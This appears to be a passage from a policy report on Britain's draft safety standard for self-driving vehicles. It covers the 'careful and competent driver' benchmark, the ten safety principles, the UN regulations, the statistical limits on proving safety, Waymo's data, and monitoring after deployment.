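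A survey by DG Cities, a consultancy in Greenwich, points more clearly towards a higher standard. Safety was not a priority for many respondents, but the survey report, *Safety first?*, concluded that making AVs safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. Telling people about the vehicles' safety features also worked better than reminding them of human error, the argument ministers have used most. The government's paper reports these findings without a sample size or any percentages, so it is hard to know how much a higher standard would increase support.

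### Why "equivalent" and not "higher"

The Act allows either level, and the June 2026 draft chooses "equivalent". The draft calls this a minimum, so companies can exceed it. The choice affects what the minister can refuse, because a vehicle that only just matches a careful driver meets the standard, even if its maker could have made it safer.

The government's main reason for not adopting a higher standard was that "higher" has no agreed definition. When it asked for one in its call for evidence, 48 respondents answered. Many of the behaviours they listed, such as obeying traffic rules and driving predictably, were ones others had already given for "careful and competent". This is a real difficulty, but the lower standard had no agreed definition either, and the government still adopted it. British prosecutors also already hold trained police drivers to a higher standard. A higher standard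 for AVs might refer to an advanced driver, as the workshop participants suggested.

Ministers also feared that extra requirements would require more evidence, slow authorisation and delay any safety benefit. This is the RAND argument for early deployment applied to a different threshold, and its strength depends on the length of the delay, which the consultation paper does not estimate. Some respondents warned that companies might take their investment elsewhere, and one thought that AVs built to a higher standard might drive so cautiously that people around them became more aggressive.

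The remaining reason was that a standard above the one in the new UN regulation on automated driving systems would give developers extra requirements to meet in Britain. The government prefers a shared international baseline that lowers costs and lets vehicles cross borders.

### The UN regulation

That regulation was still a draft when the consultation opened on 17 June 2026. The UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it on 24 June. The Straits Times reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) that fragmented national rules had worried manufacturers.

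The forum adopted two instruments (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle before sale, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and has no legal force in any of them until that country writes it into its own rules. The two instruments probably account for the conflicting start dates. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a start date roughly one month away, which matches the usual timetable for the global technical regulation. The British government's date of early 2027 is for the type approval rules in Regulation No. 185, the ones that matter for selling a car in Britain.

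Under the UN text, an AV's safety must be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The words "at least" weaken the argument for aligning with the UN standard, because a country could require more without contradicting the text. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to shape type approval, with authorisation under the 2024 Act remaining a separate British step. Britain could set a stricter standard at that step, but a foreign-approved car would then be on sale in Britain but not allowed to drive itself until its maker had produced further evidence. The government wants to avoid this outcome, which is more a commercial cost than a legal obstacle.

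Countries can also use the same phrase for different standards. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering how to assess automated lane keeping systems, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Few ordinary motorists would qualify. Under that definition, a vehicle could meet the British standard and fail the Dutch one, even though both compare it with a careful and competent driver.

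## How would a vehicle be shown to meet the standard?

The government drafted the statement of safety principles to turn "careful and competent" into something officials can check. Ministers must use the statement when authorising vehicles and in their annual assessment of vehicles already on the road. The government's consultation paper treats authorisation as the main use, so the principles are about the vehicle and how it drives.

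### The ten principles

| Subject | What a self-driving vehicle should do (principle number) |
|---|---|
| Rules | Obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions (1) |
| Control | Stay in control, even when something unexpected happens (2), and adapt to the road and the weather (4) |
| Hazards | Anticipate and detect hazards, and act early (3) |
| Other people | Behave predictably (5), improve road safety for everyone (6), interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk (7), and respond to the emergency services (8) |
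| Limits and place | Drive itself only within its design limits (9) and suit the territory where it will operate (10) |

An examiner in the passenger seat could assess most of these principles, but not Principle 6, because nobody can tell from a test drive whether a vehicle will improve road safety across Great Britain.

The draft sets no pass marks and does not rank the principles for cases where they conflict. For example, a car that brakes sharply because its sensors have picked up a child hidden from the drivers behind is following principle 3 but partly compromising principle 5. ITS UK, which represents more than 200 members in the transport technology industry, supports the draft as a foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The government has promised a separate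 consultation on the authorisation process, which is where such details would have to go.

The statement leaves out cyber security, software updates, seat belt checks, cooperation with investigators and explainability, meaning the ability to account for why a system acted as it did. The government decided that other parts of the regulatory framework should deal with these subjects. The statement also does not cover the moment when a vehicle hands control back to the user-in-charge. A car could therefore satisfy all ten principles and still be dangerous in the seconds after it asks a person to take over. This gap is acceptable only if the wider rules, which are unfinished, cover the handover.

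### Which human drivers count

Principle 10 contains the draft's only rule about statistics. If a company compares its vehicle with human drivers to argue that the vehicle is safe, or uses data derived from human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances. The data should also sufficiently represent drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

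This rules out a simple comparison with national collision figures, which cover every driver, or with American ones. The rule is also stricter than the Law Commissions' option of counting everyone who may legally drive, because it excludes a licensed, sober driver doing 40 mph in a 30 mph zone.

Suitable data are hard to find because police record collisions but not the miles people drive. Suppose, using invented figures, that drivers on a road network have 100 collisions, and investigators find that 60 involved no impairment, distraction or rule-breaking. If attentive, law-abiding driving makes up 90% of the miles, its rate is equivalent to 67 collisions over the full distance. If it makes up only 70%, the equivalent is 86. Nobody records how many miles people drive attentively, so the benchmark could change by more than a quarter depending on the share assumed. Recordings from cars fitted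 with cameras could narrow the range, but someone would have to collect them in Britain on the kinds of road where the vehicle will drive.

### Judging the driving

The government mostly avoids this problem by judging behaviour and inferring the safety of the whole fleet from it.

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle types, have produced a set of competencies for AVs. They took the framework for assessing driving examiners and applied it to how a vehicle behaves. Officials will first use the competencies in commercial pilot schemes, when companies apply for a vehicle special order, which permits vehicles that fall outside the ordinary construction rules. The government expects them to support authorisation later. The Dutch authority, RDW, is considering something similar for lane keeping systems, and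 would compare a car's driving with that of its would-be examiner in categories drawn from several human driving standards.

Engineers can also describe a careful driver with a formula. UN Regulation No. 157, the existing rules for automated lane keeping systems, includes guidance with a model driver for when another car cuts in. The model driver registers a risk once the other car has strayed 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration due to gravity. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the system should avoid it too.

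Anyone can rerun such a test and get the same answer, whereas examiners' opinions may differ. But choosing its numbers still takes judgement. The model starts braking after 1.15 seconds, sooner than the 1.6 seconds that, according to respondents in 2025, courts treat as reasonable. It is less careful in other respects than a good driver, who may slow down on seeing that a slip road is about to end, before any car has moved across.

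### The failure nobody sampled

Observed behaviour is weakest as evidence of safety when failures are rare. If a vehicle wrongly ignored a pedestrian once in every 100,000 encounters (again an invented figure), examiners who watched 1,000 encounters would have a 99% chance of never seeing the mistake. A national fleet of such vehicles, with ten million encounters a year, would make it about 100 times a year.

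The same is true of a human learner, whose test lasts well under an hour. Examiners accept a short test because they know a lot about people in general. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a yellow coat. An automated system might not, because it may have learned to recognise pedestrians from features that a person would never think of using.

In its response to the draft, the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT), a professional body, agreed that the principles should be based on behaviours, but listed situations where there is little evidence. One is a road that narrows so that two vehicles cannot pass. Human drivers judge from the other car's position and speed whether its driver intends to give way, but an AV might simply take priority where the signs grant it. Other situations include old and new lane markings both visible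 after a layout change, faded markings on a wet night, and horses on rural roads. CIHT also asked how much a system may keep learning after approval, since examiners can assess only how it behaves when they test it.

The government has two responses to the problem of rare failures. The first is the safety case required by the new UN regulation on automated driving systems. A safety case can examine the causes of failures that a sample of tests might miss. For example, a developer might show that the vehicle still detects pedestrians when low sun blinds a camera, because a second sensor works on a different principle. Under the regulation, authorities also examine the company's safety management and the quality of its simulations and track tests.

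According to the government's summary of responses, some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence thought the approach relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and compared it unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. A safety case also covers only the failures that somebody thought of, so it makes the inference from a vehicle's good behaviour to its safety much more credible but does not prove that the vehicle is safe.

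The second reply is to monitor vehicles on the road, which can reveal failures that neither testers nor developers foresaw, but only after members of the public have been exposed to them.

### Why the draft has no number

A respondent to the call for evidence and a participant in the public workshops both suggested a numerical standard. Vehicles might have to cause a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or match the safest few per cent of them. The government rejected the idea for several reasons:

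- Proving that a vehicle meets a target would take large volumes of data, and British trials and pilots will be too small to supply it in the short to medium term.
- Safety varies between types of road, so a single benchmark would mislead, and local benchmarks would need local data.
- Official statistics may not capture the full range of collisions, and data collection problems at some police forces have made regional figures unreliable.
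- Collisions are a lagging measure, so the minister would not know the result when deciding on authorisation.

The first reason is the strongest, and it can be quantified. If vehicles kill people at a rate of *r* deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of driving *m* miles without a death is e^(−*rm*). To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below *r*, a fleet must drive far enough without a death that a fleet with rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−*rm*) equal to 0.05 gives *rm* ≈ 3, so the fleet must drive about 3/*r* miles without a death.

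Britain had 1,711 road deaths in 2022, and the Department for Transport estimates that vehicles travelled roughly 325 billion miles that year. So *r* is about 5.3 deaths per billion miles, and 3/*r* is about 570 million miles. The couple of dozen cars Wolmar counted in London in October would take about 475 years to drive that far at 50,000 miles a year each.

The test is also hard for safe vehicles to pass. A fleet that caused deaths at half the average rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 570 million miles without one. After a single death, the distance needed rises to about 900 million miles. These distances are for comparison with the average driver. If careful and competent drivers cause deaths at half the average rate, which is a guess, comparison with them would require twice the distance.

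Measuring a rate takes longer than putting a ceiling on it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that vehicles would need 8.8 billion miles to establish their death rate to within 20%, if it was close to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 400 years. People sometimes quote 8.8 billion as the distance needed to prove a 20% improvement on human drivers, but for that RAND's figure is about 11 billion. Deaths are rarer per mile in Britain, so the distances are longer here:

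| At Britain's 2022 rates | Deaths | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per billion vehicle miles | 5.3 | 86 |
| Miles with none, to show a lower rate with 95% confidence | 570 million | 35 million |
| Miles to measure a similar rate to within 20% | 18 billion | 1.1 billion |

Counting less severe outcomes than deaths could solve part of the problem, as the second column suggests. Serious injuries are about 16 times as common as deaths, and minor collisions and insurance claims are more common still, so a large commercial fleet could produce useful figures within a few years. But a low rate of minor collisions does not guarantee a low rate of fatal ones.

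The government's reasons are therefore good arguments against making a numerical standard a condition of authorisation. They are much weaker arguments against using one to judge a fleet once it is large, which is mainly why the Law Commissions wanted a measurable standard. The draft concentrates on behaviour before deployment and adds no outcome measure to the two broad aims in the Act.

But the government will need some estimate before long of how safe careful and competent drivers are. Under the draft, annual monitoring will assess how far both aims are being met, and one aim is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as those drivers.

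### What the American record can show

The government relies most on evidence from Waymo's robotaxis. Besides the fall in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the consultation paper reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. These figures run to January 2025. By September 2025, Waymo's published safety data covered 127 million miles and showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That distance was still less than a quarter of the distance in the British no-deaths calculation.

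The paper also cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of robotaxi driving. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. Claims are a useful check because they do not depend on police attending the scene. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when the robotaxis were compared with recent human-driven cars that had modern driver assistance.

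Some of these percentages are based on small counts. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from the human benchmark. Accounting only for chance variation in Waymo's count, the true reduction could range from about 72%, which would still be a large improvement, to about 99%.

These results are harder to apply to Britain. They mostly compare Waymo with average American drivers, and Americans die on the roads at about twice the British rate per mile. A vehicle that halved the American death rate would only match the average driver in Britain. Reductions of 85% or 90% would still make Waymo's vehicles much safer than that driver, provided they extend to deaths and hold on narrower streets, at roundabouts and in British weather. Nobody has yet shown that they do. The results also apply only to Waymo, as the government acknowledges, and another company's software could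 be far worse.

Whether Waymo matches a careful and competent driver depends on how much safer such drivers are than average. If their rate of serious crashes is half the average, a fleet with a rate 85% below average is far safer than they are. If their rate is a tenth of the average, the fleet is more dangerous.

A more direct comparison uses a simulated driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict ahead. Waymo's researchers reconstructed a small set of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and tested both this simulated driver and Waymo's system in the position of the road user who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%, a much smaller margin than in the comparisons with average drivers. This is closer to the evidence needed under principle 10, although Waymo designed both the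 simulated driver and the system it was compared with.

### Watching the vehicles afterwards

Because so much is left unproved at authorisation, a great deal depends on later monitoring. Of the 60 respondents in 2025 who gave a view on how the government might use the principles after deployment, 57% agreed with its approach and 13% disagreed. Some also made a proposal close to what the Law Commissions had in mind, that officials should check for sound engineering and testing before deployment and compare vehicles with human drivers later, as data arrives.

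Several respondents wanted companies to report every incident, including near misses, because a cluster of near misses can indicate a fault before anyone is hurt. Others pointed out that companies might not report minor incidents, that vehicles might not register them, and that somebody must first define a near miss.

CIHT complained that the draft does not explain how the minister will monitor safety, beyond promising an annual report. It suggested "Digital Commentary Driving", named after the exercise in which learner drivers say what they see and what they intend to do. Each AV would continuously record what it perceived, what it decided and how it reacted, in a standard format. Analysts could then find cases where a vehicle noticed a cyclist late but avoided a collision, which a collision count would miss. This would produce far more evidence per mile, but someone would still have to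 decide how much delay is acceptable.

CIHT also rejected "equivalent" as the standard and asked for a significant reduction in deaths and serious injuries. It wanted principle 7 to require vehicles to prioritise vulnerable road users, where the draft mentions only safe and considerate interaction. It proposed a further principle on extra traffic, because empty cars driving between passengers could add to congestion and danger even if each one drove perfectly. An examiner cannot test for that effect, and a company cannot control how many vehicles its rivals put on the road, so extra traffic fits better in the annual assessment of whether the Act is making roads safer.

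When MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles in Westminster Hall on 25 November 2026, transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that the in-use rules will include continuing monitoring of vehicles on the road, as Salisbury (2026) reported in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*. The Institute of the Motor Industry (IMI), a professional body for the motor trade, used the debate to point out that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate AVs. A faulty repair could mean that a vehicle no longer performs as it did when officials tested it. If a technician refits a sensor one degree out of line, for example, it could misplace a pedestrian 50 metres away by nearly 90 centimetres, enough to make someone standing at the kerb appear to be in the road.
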